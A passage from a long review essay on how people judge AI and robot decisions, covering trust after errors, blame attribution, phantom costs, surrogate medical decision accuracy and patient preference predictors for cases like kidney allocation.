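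Easy errors also had some effect on participants' beliefs. Before and after the tasks, participants rated statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity", and the change in their ratings depended on whether the errors were easy or hard (p = 0.036). In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. Frequent readers didn't, perhaps because they already knew that AI systems can fail at simple things.

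Anthis and colleagues explain their result by distinguishing two properties of a machine's pattern of errors. Alignment is how well the pattern matches what the user expected. Clarity is how certain the user is about what the machine can and can't do. A calculator's abilities are unlike a person's, since it excels at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, but people rely on it without hesitation because they know what to expect. Alignment helps users reach clarity after fewer examples, but they can also reach it through experience or because the errors follow an obvious pattern.

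The pattern in the diagram study was fairly obvious in both conditions, because the failures were all at one end of the complexity scale and participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of complexity. Someone who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams could bid less for those and more for complex ones, leaving her average bid about the same. The researchers expect errors with no visible pattern to reduce reliance more than errors that are merely unlike a human's, but haven't tested this yet.

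### From one subject to another

A user who sees a machine solve a maths problem may also judge how well it would do in physics or literature. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied these inferences in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). According to Dreyfuss and Raux, the study found that people generalise only between some subjects, such as from maths to physics but not from maths to literature, and that their predictions could be inaccurate, especially for larger models. One explanation is that users expect language models to have the same combinations of abilities as humans. People who are good at maths are often good at physics, but this need not be true of a language model.

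One mistake may make users doubt only the abilities they see as related to it. A user who sees a hospital program do a sum wrong may doubt its dosage calculations but not its choice of patients. It isn't clear which subjects people would group with moral judgement. A user who sees moral judgement as a single ability will doubt how a system would drive a car after it makes a bad decision about who gets a kidney, but a user who sees these as separate skills won't.

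### Would moral mistakes have the same effect?

None of these experiments used moral mistakes, and moral choices differ from maths problems and diagrams in ways that could change the results.

The participants knew when the machine had failed because they saw the student's true ranking, the correct answer to the maths problem or a reply that was plainly useless. Users get no such feedback on a moral choice, so they compare it with their own view. Paul, who always has the car go straight, would lose confidence in a car that swerved to spare the girl, while most visitors to the Moral Machine would gain confidence in it.

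The user also has to know which cases are easy. For moral preferences, an easy case could be one on which people rarely change their answers. In that sense, human difficulty does predict a model's errors, because the model's target is a human answer. For Boerstler's participants, even a perfect model would be wrong about 1% of the time on easy pairs of patients and 14% of the time on the most divisive ones, while a model that guessed at random would be wrong half the time. If a user initially considers these two models equally likely, the chance that the model is the perfect one falls to 2% after one failure on an easy pair but only to 22% after one failure on a divisive pair, so the user is right to worry more about the easy failure.

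This argument is weaker for language models, whose mistakes can depend on wording. Mistakes like Delphi's approval of $15 million for Christmas presents look very unreasonable to a human, so the parenting experiment suggests that they would greatly reduce users' trust. Whether that loss of trust is justified depends on how often a model that makes such mistakes also gets ordinary cases wrong, which users can't tell from one example.

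The assumption of a single ability is doubtful too. If a kidney goes to the wrong patient because the model has the wrong weights, those weights will affect many later choices, but a clerk's typing error may affect only one. An onlooker can't tell which error occurred, and she may suspect bad intentions rather than low ability.

Some moral mistakes may also matter to people for reasons unrelated to prediction. If a program denied someone a kidney because of their race, Maria might refuse to let it choose again even if she believed its next thousand choices would be fine. The models of learning described here can't represent that refusal, because they treat each failure only as evidence about future performance.

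The lifeguard studies by Sundvall and colleagues are somewhat closer to a moral test, but participants rated a single decision and didn't predict how the robot would act next.

A more direct test could use Boerstler's pairs of patients. Researchers could show participants ten choices by a program that allocates kidneys, with one mistake on either an easy pair or a divisive one, and ask whether the program should make the next ten. Half the participants could be told that a doctor made the same choices. Asking all participants to predict the next ten choices as well would show whether they had lost confidence in the program's ability or objected to it for another reason.

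## What motives do users read into an unexpected choice, and whom do they blame?

Someone who sees the hospital's program pass over the patient who has waited longest may suspect that it favours parents, or that somebody at the hospital set it up to do so. These suspicions about motive affect whom she blames, and she may not care how well the program predicts.

### Two ways to explain the same choice

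The philosopher Daniel Dennett described several stances that people take to explain and predict behaviour. *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs* (Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch, 2026) applies two of them to robots. People who take the design stance predict what a system will do from what it was built to do. A vending machine should deliver one snack for the right money, so a buyer who gets three will probably assume that it is broken. People who take the intentional stance treat a system as if it had beliefs and desires, whether or not it has any. A person playing chess against a robot can plan against it if she assumes that it is trying to win, but without the intentional stance she may see its moves as random.

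Suppose the program gives a kidney to patient B when Maria would have chosen patient A. An onlooker could reason in either way:

| | Design stance | Intentional stance |
|---|---|---|
| Why did B get the kidney? | The model has the wrong weight for waiting time, or a clerk typed the wrong number. | The program cares more about parents than about people who have waited. |
| What will happen next? | The same fault will affect other cases that depend on that weight or that file. | The program will favour parents whenever it can. |
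| Who is at fault? | Whoever built the model, tested it or supplied the data. | The program, and perhaps whoever let it decide. |

For a learned model, the design and intentional stances overlap. Its weights favour some patients over others, so "it puts parents first" can be a fair summary of its design. The intentional stance misleads when an observer adds a motive that corresponds to nothing in the program, such as a wish to please a rich donor.

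### Offers that seem too good

Research on phantom costs shows how people come to imagine such motives. Phantom costs are hidden risks or bad intentions that people imagine behind an offer that seems too generous and lacks a sufficient explanation. Lebrun and colleagues describe ten earlier experiments on offers between people. In one example, participants preferred a more expensive flight to a very cheap one because they suspected that the cheap plane was unsafe. They were more willing to take the cheap flight once they learned that its seats were uncomfortable, which explained the low price.

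The effect occurs only when people expect others to act out of self-interest, an offer violates that expectation, and nobody gives a sufficient reason for the offer. People then imagine a reason and weigh the imagined drawbacks along with the real drawbacks and benefits. Adding money to an offer that was already free can therefore make people less likely to accept it.

In an invented hospital case, the program offers a kidney to Maria's brother, who joined the waiting list last month, and nobody tells him why he comes before people who have waited for years. The reason may be an unusually good tissue match, but he may wonder whether the organ is damaged or whether the hospital wants to try something out on him.

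People were more suspicious when Nao, a small humanoid robot, offered them a cookie with $2 than when it offered a cookie alone, even though a robot has no obvious use for money and so might not be expected to act out of self-interest. Some suspected a person controlling the robot rather than the robot itself. In another study, a human or robot sales agent offered a car at a discount of about 5% or 85%. People were more suspicious of the agent and its manager when the agent was described as autonomous, but no more suspicious of the car.

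### Does looking human make an agent more suspicious?

Lebrun and colleagues expected the effect to grow as the agent looked more human. They recruited 686 Americans online and analysed 664 of their responses. Participants imagined looking for a parking space in an unfamiliar area when an agent called out and showed them a free one. For half of them, the agent also promised $10 if they parked there. A picture showed the agent as one of five robots, ranging from Jibo, which barely resembles a person, to Geminoid, a replica of the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro. A sixth group saw Ishiguro himself.

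The $10 offer raised phantom costs from 3.1 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale, a large effect (d = 1.15), and made people less likely to park. The estimates imply that suspicion lowered acceptance by about 28 percentage points, while the offer otherwise raised it by 11, for a net fall of 17.

The prediction that human-likeness would increase phantom costs failed in its main test. Participants who gave the agent a higher score for anthropomorphism (human-like qualities) reported fewer phantom costs. The scale partly explains this, because it counts "trustworthy" and "friendly" as human-like qualities and subtracts points for "creepy". Geminoid, the most human-looking robot, got the lowest score of all six agents. Participants also filled in the scale after reading the offer, so their suspicion may have caused the low scores rather than resulted from them.

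Comparing the pictures avoids this problem because the researchers assigned them at random. Phantom costs averaged 4.8 for Ishiguro and 4.1 for Geminoid. They were lower for the other four robots, with no significant differences among those four. Human-likeness therefore seems to matter only at high levels, although one photograph of one man is weak evidence about humans in general.

Lebrun and colleagues write that the generous offer aroused suspicion especially when the agent was highly human-like. Their test doesn't support this, since the increase in suspicion caused by the $10 did not depend significantly on the agent (p = 0.725). People were already more suspicious of Ishiguro and his replica when the offer was only the free space.

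Participants' explanations fit the intentional stance better than the vending machine example suggests. When a robot added the $10, people mentioned its intentions more often, and programming or malfunctions less often, than when it offered only the space. However, every robot in the story spoke and pointed, unlike a vending machine.

Lebrun and colleagues conclude that people adopt the intentional stance when they might end up worse off. If so, people should often cite motives to explain why a program denied someone a kidney. This is a guess, because the experiment tested a suspicious favour rather than a harmful decision.

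### Descriptions that supply a mind

Participants may also find motives in a story because the researchers put them there. Researchers might write that a robot "knew" its plan would pollute a river and "didn't care". Participants who are asked whether the robot is responsible can then treat that mental state as a fact. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) tested the effect of such wording in seven experiments, using stories about a robot or a human whose action had good or bad consequences.

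When the wording referred to mental states, people held both the robot and the human more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones. They also rated the human's action as more intentional when the consequences were bad. This resembles the side-effect effect, an established finding that people more readily call a side effect intentional if it is harmful. The consequences made no difference to how intentional people thought the robot's action was.

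When the researchers removed the mental-state wording and clarified the question about moral responsibility, the pattern reversed. Participants saw good consequences as more intentional than bad ones, and gave more praise for good consequences than blame for bad ones, whichever agent had acted. The study suggests that people assume the best of an agent when the story doesn't mention a guilty state of mind.

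The question changed as well as the story, so we can't attribute the reversal in the responsibility ratings to the wording alone. The reversal still raises the possibility that people in other vignette studies blame robots for bad outcomes partly because the stories use verbs such as "knew" and "decided". Using the same verbs in both stories makes comparisons between humans and robots safer, but readers may still take "decided" literally for a human and loosely for a machine. In the mine train experiments, too, small changes of wording could remove the difference in blame.

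Researchers could easily check this by writing each story twice, once with "the program decided that patient B deserved the kidney" and once with "the program ranked patient B first". If a result appeared in only one version, the conclusion would need to be narrower. Journalists and hospital press offices face the same choice of wording when they describe real systems to people who will never see the code. *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces* reports that emotional information about a robot can change how intentional it seems when people look at its face.

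### Faces, hobbies and blame

People can judge the same decision as more or less moral depending on how the decision-maker looks. Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception of the Morality* describes two experiments led by Michael Laakasuo on dilemmas like the mine train. Participants read about a decision and saw a picture of a human, a conventional robot or one of two human-looking robots, iRobot and iClooney. They judged the decision less moral when a human-looking robot made it than when the human or the conventional robot did.

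Laakasuo links this to the uncanny valley, the unease people feel about robots that look almost but not quite human. On this account, people can think worse of a robot's choice without attributing a bad motive to it. Participants judged the conventional robot's choices no more harshly than the human's, so they were not objecting to machines making moral decisions in general.

People can also perceive a mind in a machine that has no face. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024, PLOS ONE) studied whether this leads people to blame the machine more, and whether other parties then escape blame. One of its examples is from 2020, when Stanford Medical Center used an algorithm to decide which staff would get the first COVID-19 vaccines. Only 7 of more than 1,300 resident physicians, many of them treating patients on the front line, received doses, while some administrators and remote workers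 were on the list. The leadership apologised and attributed the oversight to "very complex algorithms". Protesters chanted "Algorithm sucks", but some also held signs that read "We don't trust them".

In the first of three studies, 180 people read stories based on real incidents like this one and divided 100% of the responsibility among four parties. On average, they gave the AI system 8%, the programmer 40%, the company 35% and the government 17%. People who thought the system had more of a mind gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one.

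That correlation doesn't show what caused what, so the other two studies varied the description. In the second, with 163 people, some read about a vaccine program described as Tay, a tall 30-year-old who likes hiking and has a dog. They blamed the AI system more than those who read a plain description (3.0 against 2.4 on a seven-point scale). This time, participants rated each party separately, so they could blame one more without blaming another less. Those who read about Tay did not blame the company or the programmer any less.

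In the third study, 101 people again divided 100% of the blame among the parties, in a case where a system showed violent videos to a three-year-old. The scenario spelled out what each party had done.

| Share of responsibility | AI system with a personality | Plain description |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 10.2% | 5.8% |
| Company | 23.2% | 29.5% |
| AI management team | 30.1% | 31.0% |
| Programmer | 25.4% | 22.5% |
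| Government | 11.1% | 11.2% |

The evidence is thin for Joo's reading of the company's smaller share as an initial sign of scapegoating. Because the shares had to add up to 100%, any increase in the AI system's share had to reduce someone else's, and the second study found no such reduction without that rule. The third study also used one-sided tests, with p-values of 0.04 for the AI system and 0.045 for the company. Two-sided tests would double both values, putting them above 0.05.

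The higher blame for the AI system itself is more consistent, since it appeared in all three studies. It may also be reasonable, because the third study's description said that the system could "make intentional decisions", and a reader who believes that has a reason to hold it responsible. Even so, people in every version assigned most of the responsibility to humans and their organisations. If a hospital gave its kidney program a friendly name, people might blame the program a little more, but they would probably still hold the hospital responsible.

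People may also attribute a choice to the wrong part of the system. The correspondence bias is the tendency to explain people's actions by their character and overlook their situation. *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?* found that people do this with robots too, and more strongly than with humans. If the kidney went to patient B because a clerk typed 70 instead of 7, an onlooker with this bias would blame the program's priorities.

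### Outcomes, intentions and broken norms

César Hidalgo argues that the motives people read into a machine mostly don't affect how wrong they think its action is. In Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, he summarises dozens of experiments with the principle that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. Thousands of Americans reacted to scenarios such as an excavator accidentally digging up a grave or an alert system failing to warn a town of a tsunami. Some read that a human was responsible, and others a machine. They were less forgiving of machines in accidents, especially when someone was physically harmed.

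Hidalgo's team then modelled how wrong people found each action, using their ratings of the harm H and of the intention I behind it. Leaving out the smaller terms, the result has roughly this form:

$$W_{\text{human}} \approx a\,H I \qquad\qquad W_{\text{machine}} \approx b\,H$$

People judge a human's harmful action more harshly when it seems intended, but they judge a machine's mostly by the harm it causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that harm and apparent intent each run from 0 to 1, and that wrongness is harm times intent for a human and half the harm for a machine. If an action causes harm of 0.8 and looks like an accident (intent of 0.1), the human scores 0.08 for wrongness and the machine 0.40. If it looks deliberate (intent of 0.9), the human scores 0.72 and the machine still scores 0.40. The machine is therefore judged more harshly than the human when the harm looks accidental,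 and less harshly when it looks deliberate.

This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Meier and colleagues that people blame humans and machines about equally for breaking norms. Their three studies, with 628 people, used stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. In each story, a human and a machine acted independently, and each either followed or broke a norm. In the third study, the more participants blamed either the human or the machine, the less they blamed the other.

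Some of the disagreement probably comes from the scenarios. The difference Hidalgo reports is clearest in accidents, where it may be unclear whether anyone did anything wrong. A story in which an agent clearly breaks a norm leaves less room for the reader to excuse a human or suspect a machine. Hidalgo's model also allows for equal judgements. The human and the machine in the example score the same when I = 0.5, so equal blame in one set of stories doesn't refute the model.

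The two lines of research also asked different questions, since Hidalgo modelled wrongness and Meier and colleagues measured blame. The choice of question clearly matters, but it doesn't explain the disagreement in any simple way. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* compared a robot pilot with a human one in the United States, Japan and Germany. People thought the act about equally wrong in both cases but held the robot less responsible. One might have guessed the reverse, that people would judge the act differently but distribute blame equally. The gap in responsibility was medium-sized in the United States (d = 0.62) and very large in Germany (d = 1.22). Even so, the robot's average rating for responsibility was above the midpoint of the scale.

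The presence of a second agent may also matter because people can blame that agent instead, though this does not always help the human. In research described by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, almost 5,000 people considered accidents in which a human and a car shared the driving and both made mistakes. They blamed the human more than the car.

One weakness in Hidalgo's evidence is that his model uses the intention participants perceived. If nearly all of them rated the machines' intentions close to zero, the ratings would vary too little to show whether intention matters. Meier and colleagues varied norm violations, but an agent can break a norm without meaning harm.

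A better test would vary intention and outcome separately, as *Which Matters More* does in a study of how people blame other people. Its stories cover four combinations: no harm, accidental harm, attempted harm that fails, and intended harm that occurs. A failed attempt would be the most informative case for machines. For example, a developer might program a kidney system to put wealthy patients first, but the system might happen to choose the same patient a fair one would have chosen. Most people would probably mind a great deal, although they should hardly mind if they judge machines only by outcomes. But they might direct their anger at the developer.

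### Failures and deliberate choices

Experiments on trust offer a partial test, because they can keep the outcome the same and change only the reason for it. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) had 44 students go on two virtual military missions. Each student followed a partner who was supposed to detect explosives, which was a robot for half the students and a human soldier for the other half. During each mission, an explosion went off a few metres ahead but harmed no one.

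The partner then gave one of two reasons. On one mission, it admitted that it had advised the student badly because its sensor was too weak. On the other, it said that it had chosen the quickest route to save time. In both cases, it acknowledged that it had exposed the student to danger. The students rated their partner's ability, its benevolence (concern for their interests) and its integrity (whether it follows acceptable principles) on five-point scales:

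| Quality and reason given | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability, error | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ability, choice | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence, error | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Benevolence, choice | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity, error | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Integrity, choice | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

When people learned that the partner had made an error, their ratings of its benevolence and integrity returned to about where they started. The ratings did not recover when people learned that it had made a choice, and the average rating for benevolence fell further. Ratings of its ability differed little between the two explanations.

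Kox and colleagues found no difference between the human and the robot. The outcome was the same explosion each time, but the students still cared why it had happened, which counts against the claim that people judge machines by outcomes alone. However, the students rated trustworthiness, not wrongness, and with 22 students per partner the study could have missed a sizeable difference between human and robot. The two reasons also differed in tone, because only the partner that had made an error said "I failed".

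A choice to put speed before safety is not necessarily immoral, but other experiments compare failures with moral violations more directly. In *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (Nagy, Khavas and colleagues, 2025), people worked online with a robot that repeatedly broke their trust, either by performing badly or by acting immorally. The moral violations did more damage than the poor performance, both to moral trust and to people's willingness to work with the robot again. The effect on willingness matters more, since we would expect immoral behaviour to lower moral trust.

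*Trust regulation in Social Robotics (2023)* describes a laboratory session with a small humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. After the robot broke their trust, participants' moral trust in it fell significantly (p = 0.003), but their trust in its performance did not (p = 0.07). Technical problems left only 14 of the 24 participants in the analysis, too few to treat the second result as evidence that trust in performance stayed the same.

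Some evidence also suggests that people lose different amounts of trust in a robot and a human after the same violation. According to Kox and colleagues, an earlier study found that people judged a robot more harshly than a human for a failure of ability, but judged the human more harshly for a lack of benevolence or integrity. This finding fits Hidalgo's view better than Kox and colleagues' own results do. Still, all these experiments found that people can lose trust in a robot for moral reasons, and the two that directly compare reasons or violations suggest that this loss is harder to undo or makes people less willing to continue.

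It is hard to tell from the outside whether a learned model of moral preferences has failed or made a choice. If the model underestimates how much waiting time matters to Maria, that is a statistical error, much like a weak sensor's. But the program will repeatedly pass over patients who have waited a long time, and to their families this will look exactly like a decision that waiting doesn't count.

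## How well do people predict one another's moral preferences?

The hospital's program may give waiting time too little weight when it predicts Maria's choice. The realistic alternative is to ask her husband or her sister what she would choose, and relatives make mistakes too. The best measurements of those mistakes come from medicine, where families often have to say whether an unconscious patient would have wanted treatment.

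A surrogate makes decisions for someone who cannot. Most US states direct doctors to a surrogate when a patient can no longer decide and has not chosen anyone to decide for them. The surrogate is supposed to predict what the patient would have chosen and choose that, even if the surrogate would choose differently.

### How often surrogates are right

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical scenarios, such as having their heart restarted if they were in a coma after a stroke, and their surrogates separately predicted their answers. Across 151 scenarios and 19,526 pairs of answers, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's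 wishes beforehand didn't help.

Later studies found a similar average, but the results varied widely. In a 2024 review of dementia studies, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, agreement ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* (2019) cites a study of African American dialysis patients in which only 35% of patient-surrogate pairs agreed about the goals of care at the end of life. The surrogates' confidence had little to do with whether they agreed with the patient.

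The evidence is mixed on whether discussion makes surrogates more accurate. The dementia review includes a 1994 study in which prior discussion was associated with much higher accuracy, and a 1997 study in which surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about values. *I Wish I Knew* (2025), a study of older couples, however, interprets the earlier research as showing that discussions mainly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know.

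A raw percentage can also flatter surrogates. In *Informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* (2013), 200 pairs considered treatments for a stroke, starting with tPA, a drug that dissolves clots. Surrogates matched the patient 96% of the time on whether to have tPA or nothing. But 97.5% of patients wanted the drug and 97.5% of surrogates said they would, so two strangers paired at random would agree about 95% of the time. Corrected for chance with the formula used earlier for model stability, the agreement is only 0.18. The study's counts also show how someone would have done by giving the most common answer every time:

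| Choice | Surrogates | Expected by chance | Always the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| tPA or no treatment | 96% | 95% | 97.5% |
| tPA or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 86% | 90.5% |
| tPA or a standard clinical trial | 74% | 71% | 78.5% |

In all three cases, the patients' relatives did slightly worse than a stranger who knew what most people want. Relatives don't have survey results, though, and knowing the person should matter more when opinion is divided. But it didn't in the fourth scenario, a different kind of trial, where agreement was no better than chance.

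Some of these prediction errors are probably unavoidable. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients unpredictably changed their wishes.

Treatment wishes are also only partly moral judgements. Whether Maria would want a ventilator depends on how much pain or dependence she could tolerate, as well as her beliefs about the value of life and what she owes her family. Her view on which of two strangers should get a kidney depends much less on her own comfort. Her husband may predict her treatment wishes better because he has heard her talk about hospitals but never about waiting lists, or he may predict her view on the kidney better because he knows her sense of fairness better than her fear of machines. The 68% figure is therefore only a rough benchmark for how well people predict moral preferences, and it could be too high or too low.

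### Starting from one's own view

People often predict others' views by asking what they would think themselves and then correcting for differences. Suppose Tom predicts Maria's choice between the two patients from the first section. Patient A has waited two years longer, and patient B has two more dependants. Maria gives 0.5 points to each year and 0.2 to each dependant, so she favours A by 0.6. Tom gives 0.2 to each year and 0.5 to each dependant. If he moves a third of the way towards Maria's weights, he will use 0.3 and 0.4, which put B ahead by 0.2. He will therefore predict the wrong patient even though he adjusted in the right direction.

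Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004) tested this account in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*. In some of their experiments, participants had extra information about what a speaker meant by an ambiguous message, and judged how other people would understand it. Their estimates were biased towards their own reading. This bias grew when they had to hurry and shrank when they could earn money for accuracy, as one would expect if adjusting takes effort and people stop too early. Relatives making decisions in an intensive care unit have little time and are under great stress, so their predictions may also be biased towards their own views.

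The same habit affects guesses about how common one's views are. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed thought most other students would agree too, and those who refused thought most would refuse. The two groups can't both be right, but a student who knows nothing else about the others can reasonably treat her own answer as a sample of one. She makes a mistake if she gives that sample too much weight when better evidence is available.

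Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2011) found in *The Closeness-Communication Bias* that people can be worse at taking the perspective of someone close to them than that of a stranger. In one experiment, people followed directions from a friend or a stranger who could not see all the objects they could. Those directed by a friend were more likely to reach for an object that the friend could not see. In another, people said ambiguous phrases to their spouse and to strangers, and overestimated how well they had conveyed their meaning, especially to their spouse. Savitsky and colleagues suggest that people keep track of a stranger's point of view because they know they have to, and make less effort to do so with someone close. Neither experiment involved moral choices, but this tendency would help explain why the confidence of the dialysis patients' surrogates was such a poor guide.

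### Misjudging political opponents

People can make the reverse mistake when predicting the morals of someone they dislike. In *People believe political opponents accept blatant moral wrongs, fueling partisan divides*, Puryear, Kubin and colleagues (2024) report eight studies of American Democrats and Republicans. Each side overestimated how many of their opponents approve of acts almost everyone condemns, such as embezzlement and child pornography. People who held this belief more strongly tended to see their opponents as less than fully human.

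People would have predicted well here by starting from their own views. A Democrat who thinks embezzlement is wrong would nearly always have been right to assume that Republicans agree. But people rely less on their own views when the other person seems unlike them. They therefore risk assuming too much agreement with friends and too little with opponents, and both errors come from misjudging how similar the other person is. This also suggests that the surrogate studies, which pair people with relatives and partners, don't measure human moral prediction at its worst.

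### Judges, recruiters and radiologists

People may not notice how poorly they understand one another. In 2013, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent and received a six-year sentence, based partly on an algorithm's estimate of his risk of reoffending. He appealed because the algorithm was proprietary, so nobody could see how it had produced the estimate. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, point out that judges also assess defendants every day without explaining how, and that this attracts much less concern.

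Their explanation is that people only think they understand human decisions better than algorithmic ones. In three experiments with about 400 people each, participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood the way a person or an algorithm makes a decision. Half had to explain the process in detail first.

| Decision | Human | Algorithm | Human, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
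|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a defendant will reoffend | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| How good a job applicant's interview was | 5.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| What an MRI scan shows | 4.7 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.6 |

People rated their understanding of both lower after trying to explain what each does, but the drop was much larger for the human judge. This removed most of the apparent advantage in understanding a judge.

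Two further experiments suggest that projection is part of the reason. In one, some participants read that ordinary people find it easy to assess a defendant's risk, and others read that people find it very difficult. This changed how well they thought they would understand their own assessment, and it also changed the illusion about the judge. Ratings of how well they understood the judge fell by 1.4 points after the explanation in the "easy" group and by only 0.5 in the "difficult" group. The illusion about the algorithm did not change significantly. In the other experiment, participants first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist or from an algorithm. This reduced the fall in ratings for the radiologist from 1.1 points to 0.4, but hardly changed the fall for the algorithm.

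Bonezzi and colleagues measured people's sense of understanding rather than their actual understanding. People might still understand a recruiter's thinking somewhat better than a program's, and the recruiter still scored 0.8 points higher after the explanations. People also project onto machines, as the experiments on maths problems showed, but they seem to do it less and so feel they understand the machine's decisions less well.

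People who demand transparency from the kidney program may therefore be applying a double standard. Maria's husband may object that nobody can tell why the program predicted patient B, even though he couldn't explain his own prediction. The better response is to require reasons from him too, rather than drop the requirement for the program.

### Relatives and programs on the same questions

Surrogates correctly predicted patients' treatment wishes 68% of the time, while several models in earlier sections predicted kidney choices with around 90% accuracy. These figures don't show whether people or models predict better, because the questions differed in difficulty. A fair comparison would have both predict the same people's answers to the same questions, which few studies have done.

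An early study, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), compared surrogates with a simple rule that Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler based on opinion surveys. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment only if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate. It was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4% on the same scenarios, which were easier than those in the full review.

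A rule that takes no account of who the patient is therefore did as well as people who had often known the patient for decades. The researchers had to use some judgement in applying the rule to vaguely worded scenarios, but it seems unlikely that a small change in the wording would have put the relatives far ahead.

Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, compared models fitted to survey answers from 1,811 people in Switzerland with the participants' partners. The task was to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used the kind of information found in medical records, and a third used more detail about the person's preferences. All three predicted better than the partners, and the best reached 70.6% accuracy.

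This is the best evidence so far that a fitted model can predict better than a close relative, although it concerns a single treatment and a hypothetical question. The 70.6% accuracy is also less impressive if most participants gave the same answer. If 65% wanted resuscitation, a program that always predicted "yes" would be right 65% of the time.

Other studies did not compare models' predictions with people's. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (2026) tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients generated from real cancer patients' answers, so there were no spouses who could predict the same choices. For kidney allocation, *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) fitted a small neural network to 20 of each respondent's choices and predicted the rest with 82% accuracy, or 76% in a version that allowed for indecision. Language models that received the same 20 choices as examples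 improved little or not at all. Researchers could easily add a human comparison to the kidney study by asking each respondent's partner to predict the same answers.

### A predictor for one patient

The Swiss models belong to a line of proposals that began with the 2007 rule. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026), Annette Rid and David Wendler set out the formal version in 2014. Their patient preference predictor would use a large survey to estimate a patient's wishes from those of people with similar traits, such as age, sex and religion. Critics replied that even an accurate prediction fails to respect the patient, because it uses facts about other people instead of her own reasons.

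Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) tried to meet this objection in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. They describe S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state six months after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. The survey-based predictor might show that most young women like S would refuse it. Earp and colleagues propose training a language model further on material from S herself, such as emails, medical records, questionnaires and choices between imagined treatments. The model could then predict that S, unlike most young women like her, would want tube feeding to continue.

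Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the proposal fails whether or not S's emails reveal what she wanted. If they do, her family and doctors can read the emails themselves, which keep more of the context than a model would. If they don't, the model can at best rely on what people in general want, though its answer would seem to represent S's own wishes.

The kidney results partly support this argument. Nobody could work out someone's weights by looking at 20 of their choices between patients, but a small model fitted to those choices could predict new ones well. A person's choices can therefore be useful evidence even when people can't interpret them by eye, and a model is sometimes necessary. But the language models in that study gained almost nothing from the same choices, which is what Marchegiani fears. They only saw the choices as examples in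 a prompt, and further training on them might work better.

Sharadin (2024), in *Personalized patient preference predictors are neither technically feasible nor ethically desirable*, argues that developers could build such a predictor in many reasonable ways, using public or private posts from one platform or several, and that the versions would give different predictions for the same patient. Doctors would need a principled way to choose between them. Family members also disagree, as S's did, but they can talk to each other about why.

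Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, reply to these and other critics. Some critics would rather spend the money persuading people to write down their wishes in advance, but Earp and colleagues answer that decades of such efforts have achieved little. They accept that language models are sensitive to wording, and say that only testing can show whether the models would still do better than surrogates. They also agree with one critic, Schwan, that the aim should be to follow the patient's deeper values rather than to forecast her every choice. On this view, a patient who would have refused a drip only because she was terrified of needles should still get the drug. The choice a person makes can therefore differ from the one she endorses, which makes the predictor harder to test, since a survey answer may reflect her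 fear rather than her values.

Earp and colleagues' most optimistic evidence comes from a study in which researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each, then had language models answer a social survey in their place. The models matched participants' answers about 85% as often as the participants repeated their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues describe this as an accuracy of about 85%, and say that reaching something similar in medicine would be much better than most surrogates. But if people repeated 80% of their answers, the models would have matched 0.85 × 80%, or 68%, which is the surrogates' average.

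NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between an early prototype and its participants, but not how many people took part or whether they chose before seeing the prototype's suggestion. Without those details, the figure can't be compared with the others.

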